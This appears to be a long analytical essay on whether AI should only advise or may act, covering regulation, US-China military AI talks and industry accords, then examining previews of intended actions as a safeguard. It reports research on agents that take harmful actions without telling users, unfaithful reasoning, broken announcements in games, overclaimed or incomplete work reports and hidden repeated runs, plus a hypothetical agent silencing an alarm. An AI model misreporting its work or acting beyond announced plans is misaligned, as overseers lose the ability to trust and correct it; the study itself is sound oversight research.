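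The Act set August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

A company that breaks the oversight rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If regulators detect one breach in ten, the expected fine is at most €30 million. An unsupervised agent that added more than that to profits would still be worth using, unless the company also feared lawsuits or losing customers.

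An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a German credit agency that only supplied scores to lenders. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the score is only advice to the lender.

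Medical rules vary with the decision. A 2016 American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. This gives developers an incentive to build software that only advises. But in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed professional, not software alone, make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A breach of that rule has a good chance of being discovered, because the patient receives the refusal and has a strong reason to challenge it.

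### Weapons, and what the United States and China have agreed

Armed forces are under more pressure to automate than most companies, and outsiders see less of what they do. Gwern's essay describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and how there were signs that the pilots were starting to rubber-stamp decisions. By 2019, Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording can allow a weapon to choose its own targets once a commander has decided to use it.

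The firmest international commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, not an AI, would always decide whether to use them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Outsiders could not easily check compliance, but neither government has much to gain from handing the decision to a machine. In the game, acting alone probably scores less than 10, so restraint may hold without inspectors.

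In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader commitment in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain two different promises, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the second promise alone, a drone could pick an individual target without human involvement during an operation that a general had approved.

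"Involved" is also a weak word, since it could mean anything from making the decision to watching a screen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. If one government later let an AI launch an attack, the other would have no agreed text to cite and usually could not tell from the attack whether a person had approved it.

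The two leaders were further apart on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that their governments had agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel could help after an accident, but it doesn't oblige either side to prevent one.

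The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China would accept limits on its AI capabilities, because its government would regard them as arms control, of which it is sceptical. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed two agreements nine months after it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. This would be easier to achieve, but it wouldn't hold either country to advisory AI.

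### Proposals to limit what AI may do

Most recent proposals from governments and companies accept that AI will act and try to control it. On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

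Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties, does not limit the speed of development and does not require companies to publish the audits. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by encouraging more safety work, but it does not reduce what each lab gains from speeding up. Even if every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by speeding up development.

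A stricter agreement might conflict with competition law. If companies agreed not to sell agents, they would be withholding a product their customers want, and a regulator could see this as a cartel. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on price or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A government that imposed the rule itself would avoid much of this problem.

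Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is written for models that act rather than only advise. It also binds only Microsoft, so if following it makes Microsoft's agents slower or less successful, rivals can take its customers.

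The Manchester Compact is a British proposal for an agreement among the G20 countries during the UK's 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails", none of which forbids an AI to act. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good.

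It may not yet be possible to guarantee the first guardrail. Britain's AI Security Institute sees serious weaknesses in today's safety methods and no dependable evidence that they would hold up in stronger models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact also needs support from governments that disagree about global rules, and the British government is seeking that agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

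Two proposals from 2025 would forbid some kinds of action. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues distinguish levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the highest, a model writes and runs its own code without human constraints. They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and they oppose building systems at the highest level. One of their examples is a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported an attack by about 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people found the error by comparing the warnings with other systems. The objection is that this limit is hard to enforce. Coding agents already write and run programs, and whether one counts as fully autonomous can depend on a setting the user changes.

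The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. His essay *Keep the Future Human* calls on governments to prevent AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. Systems with only one or two of these properties would still be allowed, including powerful tools and narrow agents such as self-driving cars. The essay proposes legal limits on the computing used to train and run a model, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. Those developers would have to pay for harm their systems caused to other people, even if no one proved negligence.

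A limit on computing power is easier to check than a ban on autonomy, because very large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But it restricts what a model can do, not whether it is allowed to act, so a company could stay below the limit and still run its adviser in a loop that carries out the advice. As training methods improve, a model of any given size can also do more. The limit would need wide international support too. Yoshua Bengio, who favours AI without goals, warned that Canadian companies would probably lose out if only the United States and China had the most powerful systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. Countries with this worry may hesitate to restrain their own developers first.

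| Proposal | Does it forbid action? | Could others see a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | No, it requires controls and audits | The auditor could, but need not tell the public |
| Microsoft's draft code | No, it requires obedience to people | Partly, by testing released models |
| Manchester Compact | No, it requires control, disclosure and checks | Yes, if independent experts get enough access |
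| Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues | Yes, at the highest level of autonomy | In products on sale, but rarely inside a company |
| Aguirre | Yes, for systems that are also general and highly intelligent | Large training runs, but not a loop around a smaller model |

Breaches are most likely to be visible where an agent has to deal with outsiders. A regulator could buy a personal agent and see whether it makes purchases without asking. If d were close to 1 here, a fine only slightly larger than the gain from acting would be enough to deter a breach. No comparable test exists for an agent that a company runs on its own computers, so an inspector would need access to the company's logs and some assurance that they were complete.

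## What a stated intention must do to be a safeguard

If companies and governments can't hold each other to using systems that only advise, they could still insist that a system announce each action before taking it. Bostrom called this a preview. The AI describes what it is about to do and what it expects to happen as a result, then waits for a person to consent. This stated intention protects people only if it leads them to refuse the actions they should refuse.

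### Previews and reports

Karnofsky's tool AI ends its work with a similar text, but the report he described in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* also includes other actions that score well. In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky imagined an interface that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). A bare preview covers only the plan the system has chosen, so the reader has nothing to compare it with.

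The other difference is who acts after the person says yes. This hardly matters if the person always says yes. Suppose an adviser and an agent each propose the same 100 changes a year to the facilities manager, and five are harmful. All five harms occur if the manager carries out all the adviser's plans as written, or if the manager approves all the agent's previews and the agent does what it announced. If the manager refuses three of the harmful changes, two harms occur in either case.

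An adviser has one advantage over an agent when a person can carry out its plan by hand, because the person does what the plan says, whereas an agent can announce one thing and do another. But in *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong expected a very capable adviser's best plan to be something like "type this sequence of commands". Someone who pastes in commands they can't read depends on the AI's description of them as much as someone who approves an agent's action.

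### Three links

Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that he had given a lot of thought to what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. Following a single harmful action makes it somewhat more precise. A stated intention stops the action only if three things happen:

1. The statement matches what the system is going to do.
2. The statement mentions the harmful effect, or includes enough for this particular reviewer to work it out.
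3. The reviewer refuses in time.

The chance of stopping a harmful action is therefore

P(match) × P(mention, given a match) × P(refusal in time, given both)

If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, so the safeguard stops 36% of harmful actions. The true figure would be a little higher, because a nervous reviewer sometimes refuses a harmful plan for the wrong reason. A perfect reviewer would raise the product only to 0.72, because at least one of the first two links fails in the other 28% of cases. To stop 95% of harmful actions, three equally reliable links would each have to work about 98.3% of the time.

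The words "given a match" and "given both" matter when the numbers come from separate tests. Suppose a system accurately describes 100 harmful actions, half with obvious harms and half with subtle ones. Its statements mention the harm in all 50 obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. The reviewer refuses 35 of the obvious cases and 5 of the subtle ones, which is half of those 80. A researcher who tested reviewers only on obvious harms would find a 70% refusal rate and predict that the safeguard stops 50% of harmful actions, when it actually stops 36%.

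Whether a stated intention is reviewed in time depends on what the agent does when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the agent waits for approval, the work is delayed while the reviewer is on holiday, but if it goes ahead after an hour unless somebody objects, it treats the reviewer's absence as consent.

Experiments have measured how often systems do what they announce and how often reviewers object. It is harder to measure what an accurate statement leaves out.

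### One plan at three levels of detail

Suppose the manager's energy agent plans to switch off the standby chiller. The monitoring software would then report a fault every hour, so the agent also plans to silence an alarm. That alarm is the one that wakes the night engineer if the main chiller fails.

The plan does harm by breaching the insurance contract, which only the manager knows about, and by disabling the alarm, which is in the agent's records but unknown to the manager. The table shows the plan at three levels of detail.

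| Level of detail | What the manager reads | Insurance breach | Lost alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | "Cut cooling costs by $14,000 a month without changing server temperatures" | Hidden, because the sentence names no machine | Hidden |
| Six steps | Among others, "switch off the standby chiller" and "update alarm settings to match" | Visible to anyone who remembers the contract | Hidden behind the word "update" |
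| All 340 commands | Among others, one that deletes the phone number for alarm 17 | Hard to spot, because the chiller appears only as "unit 2" | Visible only to someone who knows what alarm 17 does |

The six-step version is best for catching the insurance breach, but only the full list of commands contains the detail about the alarm. At 20 seconds per command, reading that list would take almost two hours, and few people would do it. In *Waypoint* (2026), an interview study of how programmers review coding agents' plans, one participant would read at most a page before accepting a plan.

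The manager could start with the six steps and ask for more. *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, treats this as part of the design problem. The user should be able to confirm that a plan is acceptable by asking a series of further questions. Asking what would happen differently under the plan if the main chiller failed would reveal that the plan disables the alarm, but the manager has to think to ask that. The programmers in *Waypoint* often checked whether the agent had understood their request, rather than whether its proposal would work. An agent could pass a check of its understanding and still disable the alarm.

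### Choosing what goes into the summary

Something has to choose which of the 340 commands, and which of their effects, to include in the six steps, and Armstrong thought that choice was nearly the whole problem. A superintelligent planner would present even a plan that would kill all humans as steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. People would depend on the system's own summary to learn what those steps would lead to.

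He pointed out that if designers graded summaries by whether people later agreed with them, a plan that rewired people's minds until they agreed would get full marks. If designers instead used a fixed definition of a good summary and forgot to include something, such as people's freedom to run their own lives, the system could sacrifice it and the summary would score just as well. The definition therefore has to cover everything people care about. Designers of an agent face the same task when they write its goals, and the preview was supposed to make that unnecessary.

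The difficulty also arises on a small scale. Suppose the designers tell the energy agent to list the five effects with the largest expected yearly cost. The main chiller fails at night once in fifty years, and without the alarm such a failure would destroy $500,000 worth of servers. Losing the alarm therefore has an expected cost of $10,000 a year, and five routine costs of $12,000 each would push it off the list. If the agent ranked effects by their worst case instead, the loss of the alarm would appear near the top, but so would fires, floods and other remote disasters that almost any change makes slightly more likely. With either rule, the designers decide in advance which effects the manager gets a chance to object to.

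Armstrong thought that spot-checks on summaries would be better than nothing but not much of a security measure. This seems right for a plan that transforms the world once, because once anyone could compare the summary with the result, it would be too late to correct the standard. The manager is in a better position, because if somebody discovers in March that an alarm is missing, the designers can require every summary from April onwards to list changes to alarms.

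One reader objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque planner, and that people could follow a transparent planner's reasoning, with weaker AIs monitoring stronger ones where necessary. The networks developers have since built are mostly opaque, which weakens the objection to Armstrong's assumption.

### Effects the system doesn't know it should mention

A good standard for summaries doesn't help with effects that the system treats as unimportant. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace imagined a genie that tries hard to do what its user wants but has partly misunderstood the user's values. If the genie knows that the user would hate an effect, it will drop the plan without being told. If it wrongly believes that the effect doesn't matter, it will leave the effect out of its preview, because any short description of a large and complicated future has to omit almost everything. A preview helps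 only when the genie is unsure whether an effect would bother the user.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the same condition to a system that can question its user before and during a task. The questions help only if the system has "successfully identified" a situation as ambiguous.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a genie considers 100 harmful plans. It recognises 60 as unacceptable and drops them, is unsure about 10, and is confidently wrong about 30. Previews can then catch at most 10 of the 40 harmful plans it proposes, so the middle link is 0.25. A better genie that drops 85, is unsure about 3 and is confidently wrong about 12 does much less harm overall. But its middle link falls to 3 of 15, or 0.2, because a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones it has no reason to mention.

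Grace's argument applies more strongly to long plans than to short ones. The agent doesn't know that switching off the standby chiller could matter to an insurer, so that effect falls outside the middle ground. The preview can still work, because the agent can hardly describe a six-step plan without naming the chiller, and the manager can connect it to the insurer. The actions listed in a short plan are often enough to reveal a harm. With a plan of a million steps, the reader depends on the system to pick out the effects, so the argument applies in full.

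Grace's genie at least means to mention what might upset its user. Current agents don't reliably do so. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a page or email contained a fact about a person that made the requested action harmful. When the fact was on a page the agent had to pass through, every run with a DeepSeek model loaded that page before the decision, but 39% to 87% of those runs still ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact appeared.

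In each of three sets of runs, agents that took the harmful action told the user at most about one time in twenty. They took it without telling the user in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of cases, and took it and told the user in 1.3%, 1.6% and 0.7%. An agent that had to describe each action before taking it might tell the user more.

Often the agents hadn't looked. When the fact was in an email that the task didn't require them to open, most agents almost never opened it. One DeepSeek model with its reasoning switched on opened the email in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs where it didn't open the email. Some of this gap may arise because the model was already more cautious in the runs where it opened the email. Still, the gap suggests that developers could improve the middle link by making an agent search for reasons against an action before it writes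 the preview.

### Whether people can check a plan they couldn't have made

Even a complete and honest statement may not convey the harm. Yudkowsky's example in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* is an AI that proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The sequence leaves nothing out, but people can't tell by reading it whether the protein will fold as the AI claims. (Software can now predict how many proteins fold, but a reviewer who relies on it is trusting a second program.)

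Yudkowsky made the point more generally in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they don't know. Similarly, a plan much better than anything people could devise will probably rely on facts they don't know, so they won't be able to work out all its effects. He concluded that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it.

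The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this conclusion probably wrong and clearly overconfident in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply from the same year. He wrote that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field of research and development. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

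However, seeing that a site works doesn't show that it is secure. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than generating because they have in mind problems that happen to be easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it stops. In the discussion he added that checking is hardest when the author may be trying to fool the checker, who then has to rule out every possible trick.

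One commenter answered that a checker doesn't have to judge every program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the checker can send it back and ask for a plainer one. The manager could likewise refuse any plan they can't follow. They would lose some good plans, so the dispute is then about how much those plans are worth. For the electricity bill, the loss is small, because anyone can understand the plan to move the computing jobs to the night, which saves $11,000 a month. Yudkowsky thinks that humanity's survival depends on a decisive act that people couldn't check. Christiano denies that any single act has to be decisive, and expects AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as ordinary safety research.

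The same commenter pointed out that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment, uses this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. Suppose a second model found half of the harms that the energy agent's statements left out. The middle link would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and the share of harmful actions stopped would rise from 36% to 40.5%. The gain is small because the reviewer still accepts half of the harmful plans even when the harm is stated, though a blunt warning might lead the reviewer to refuse more often.

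The case in which the second model finds nothing remains difficult. Another participant asked how anyone could trust a report that a plan has no problems, which is much harder to confirm than a report of a specific problem. The first commenter generally thought that delegating work to AI, like delegating it to people, requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard is reasonable for refunds and cooling schedules, where the manager can survive some mistakes and learn from them. It isn't enough for an action that could cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time it goes wrong.

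### Approving a plan in stages

When an action can be undone, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the statement alone. *From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists the option of breaking a genie's changes into stages and reviewing the results after each one. The manager could let the agent switch off the standby chiller for an hour, then a night, then a week.

Suppose that 64% of harmful plans get past the first review, and that each of the three trials has a 30% chance of exposing the harm in a plan that is still running. The share that survives all three is 0.64 × 0.7³, or 22%. So the manager stops 78% of harmful plans before they become permanent, compared with 36% from the statement alone, but must do up to four reviews instead of one.

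The trials help only if the harm appears while the manager can still reverse the action. Neither harm in the chiller plan would appear in time. The insurer won't object until there is a claim, and the missing alarm makes no difference until the main chiller fails at night. If that happens once in fifty years, the chance of it happening during a one-week trial is about one in 2,600.

Splitting a plan into stages can also hide its overall effect. Suppose an agent asks five times, a few weeks apart, to retire a tenth of the building's original spare cooling capacity. Each request looks harmless, but after five approvals half the spare capacity is gone, which the manager might never have accepted as a single proposal. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post raised a more ominous possibility, that a series of steps could be the start of an attempt to seize control of the world, and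 said that checking for this may be very hard. The agent should therefore describe the complete plan at the start and repeat it at every stage, with a running total of what has already changed.

An agent can't always describe its whole plan in advance. If the second stage depends on what the agent learns in the first, it can honestly say only how it intends to choose what to do next. Someone who approves "test three settings and adopt the best one" is trusting the agent's idea of "best", unless the agent comes back for approval after the test.

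### What a false statement leaves behind

A stated intention is also a written prediction, which people can compare with the system's logs afterwards. Suppose auditors check one action in ten at random and always recognise a false statement. After 20 false statements, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that they have found at least one. Finding one gives the owner a reason to distrust the system's other statements and to switch it off. Predictions with dates and amounts, like those in Karnofsky's report, are the easiest to audit. For example, auditors can check in April whether "The bill will fall by $14,000 in March, and no server will exceed 27 degrees" was right.

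An omission is much harder to catch this way. An auditor who compares "Update alarm settings to match" with the log will find that the agent did update them. If developers train a system to avoid statements that auditors can prove false, it may learn to write vague ones instead. The first link would then look better even though the middle link had got worse.

One remedy is to require every preview to list all the settings the action will change and to end with "nothing else will change". Leaving out the alarm then makes the statement false. Ordinary software can also enforce the list by blocking any command that would change a setting not on it, which deals with much of the first link. But a list of settings can't cover effects outside the control system, such as the insurer's right to refuse a claim.

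An audit also comes after the action. It can protect the company from the agent's next misleading statement, but if the main chiller fails on the first night, the company won't learn from the log which command silenced the alarm until the next morning.

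## Whether systems do what they say they will do

A preview protects nobody if the system then does something else. Fidelity is how closely a system's actions match its stated intentions. Published rates of mismatch range from under 1% to almost 99%, partly because researchers compare different things under similar names.

Suppose the energy agent says it will move 40 computing jobs to the night because electricity is cheaper then, and later reports that it has moved all 40. A researcher could check whether the night price led to the choice, whether the agent moved the jobs and did nothing else, or whether the report is true. Only the second check tests whether the agent did what it said it would do. But the manager will also use the stated reason to guess what the agent would do if the night price rose, and anyone who approves work in stages relies on the report about one stage when deciding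 on the next.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Researchers test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models usually gave the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning read as though the model had worked out the answer.

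Those models date from early 2025, and the reasoning of newer ones may be harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some answers also depend more than others on the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the result depends on the difficulty of the task. If an error in a step doesn't change the answer, the answer can't have depended much on that step.

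A model can reason correctly and still not act on its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down their chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, their rule for choosing and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%. It wrote that it should raise if the gap was more than five points, but then decided only to match the bet. It broke its own rule in 13.9% of decisions, nearly always by playing more cautiously than the rule called for. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate to 6.8%.

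### Plans and the actions that follow

Once the poker models stated a decision, they almost always carried it out. When Wang asked them to state the decision on a separate labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 1.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 1.4%, but the model included the line in only 62% of its responses.

When a program had to find the decision in ordinary prose instead, the apparent mismatch for Claude and Gemini rose to between 22% and 26%. Most of this was the program's misreading, because a sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" names two actions. An approval step should therefore make the agent state its action in a fixed format. Otherwise an auditor may wrongly conclude that the agent didn't do what it said it would.

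In poker, the decision and the action come in the same response. Systems follow plans with several steps much less reliably. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, two sets of web-browsing tasks and software repair. Each model wrote a plan and then worked one step at a time with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the actions matched every declared step in order.

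The share of faithful runs ranged from 12%, for Gemma 4 on software repair, to 68%, for DeepSeek V4 on one of the browsing sets. Models followed longer plans less often. On the other browsing set, DeepSeek followed 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten. These figures are roughly consistent with each step having an 80% chance of being carried out at the planned point, which would give 33% for five steps and 7% for twelve. The leading commercial models might do better, but they also take on longer tasks.

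This measure is both too strict and too lenient for judging a safeguard. An agent fails if it swaps two harmless steps, but passes if it carries out all six announced steps and also deletes the phone number for alarm 17, because the measure allows extra actions between the steps. *From Plan to Action* (2026) proposes separate scores for skipped phases, phases out of order and actions outside the plan. A manager who has approved a plan should care most about actions outside it. Combining the scores can hide these actions, since an agent that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 still has a geometric mean of 0.79.

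A general promise is even less informative than a plan. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked three models how firmly they would comply with their instructions. Every model expressed a strong or absolute commitment in every run. Under pressure, they then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The pledges were no help in predicting which runs these would be, because they were all about equally firm.

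The worst figures come from games in which breaking one's word can pay. For *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put five AI players in a group for ten rounds. In each round, the players planned in private, announced what they would do, and then acted. When a single model filled all five places, the results depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
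| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 62%, where one player must bear a cost for the rest |
| GPT-5.2 | 15%, in the same effort game | 97%, where diners split a restaurant bill |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10%, where players share a fishing lake | 99%, where a bar is fun only if it is under half full |

A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In the restaurant game, the Llama players announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the group better off. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which studies single-round games, therefore classifies each broken promise by its effect on the player's own reward and on the group's.

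Models in these games lost nothing by making announcements and weren't bound by them, and the energy agent isn't competing with the manager, so the percentages are a poor forecast for an ordinary workplace. They do show that a model that always keeps its word in one setting may break it most of the time in another. A good record on cooling schedules is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would negotiate with an electricity supplier.

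### Reports of finished work

Models' reports on their own work are often wrong, even though a report should be easier to get right than a plan. The work is over, the model usually still has the record of it, and facts that turned up later can't explain an inaccurate report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to look for security faults in a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' input limits. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time.

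The share of incomplete reviews with misleading responses ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. More capable models within the same family weren't more honest about gaps. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents improved coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. However, the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to all work.

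In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and agents. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a claim that was false or went further than the agent's records could support. In one conversation, an agent reported that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The agent had made the change, but its code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

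In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. Fixing such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Research write-ups have the same weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a better way of training models. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless method's scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above average. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

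Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye note that these passages contained no direct untruths. The passages left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, so a check for false sentences would have missed the problem.

### Why statements and actions come apart

Suppose the energy agent says it will move the computing jobs but then switches off the standby chiller instead. There are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

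The agent may have learned that customers need the results of those jobs by noon. In that case, dropping the plan was sensible, but the agent was wrong to treat the manager's approval of the old plan as approval of the new one.

An agent that doesn't do what it said it would may have predicted its own behaviour badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models and model variants to predict their behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect linear match. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

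Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour slightly better than its own answers did. The answers therefore seem to have contained some information about AI systems as a group and very little about the particular model answering. Asking about "you" instead mainly made the predictions more flattering.

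Previews have an advantage over these predictions because the announcement usually stays in the model's input while it acts. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when stated intentions stayed in the input, they predicted behaviour substantially, though how strongly varied by task. An agent should therefore announce a specific action just before taking it and keep the announcement in its input. This is much better evidence of what it will do than its answers to a questionnaire about how it would behave next year.

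Agents can also promise things they have no way of doing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) extends the philosopher John Searle's idea that a promise is defective if the speaker can't keep it to agents whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. The energy agent might write that it will check the chiller again tomorrow, although no software will start it then and it keeps no notes between sessions.

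Training may reward an agent for claiming to have done work it hasn't done. Suppose a grader gives 8 points to a report of complete work, 5 to an honest report of partial work and 0 to a false claim that it catches. An agent that has done half the work scores more on average by claiming to have finished if the grader catches fewer than 37.5% of false claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of their results. Another is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and models would make false claims only on tedious jobs.

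Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has published results for the same models without that training, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

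The agent may have misled on purpose, planning from the start to switch off the chiller. Shi and colleagues looked for this by comparing each broken announcement with the player's earlier private plan. In the games with the most broken announcements, players had planned over 90% of the breaks, writing beforehand that they would announce one thing and do another. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in the volunteering game, and the rest looked more like changes of mind.

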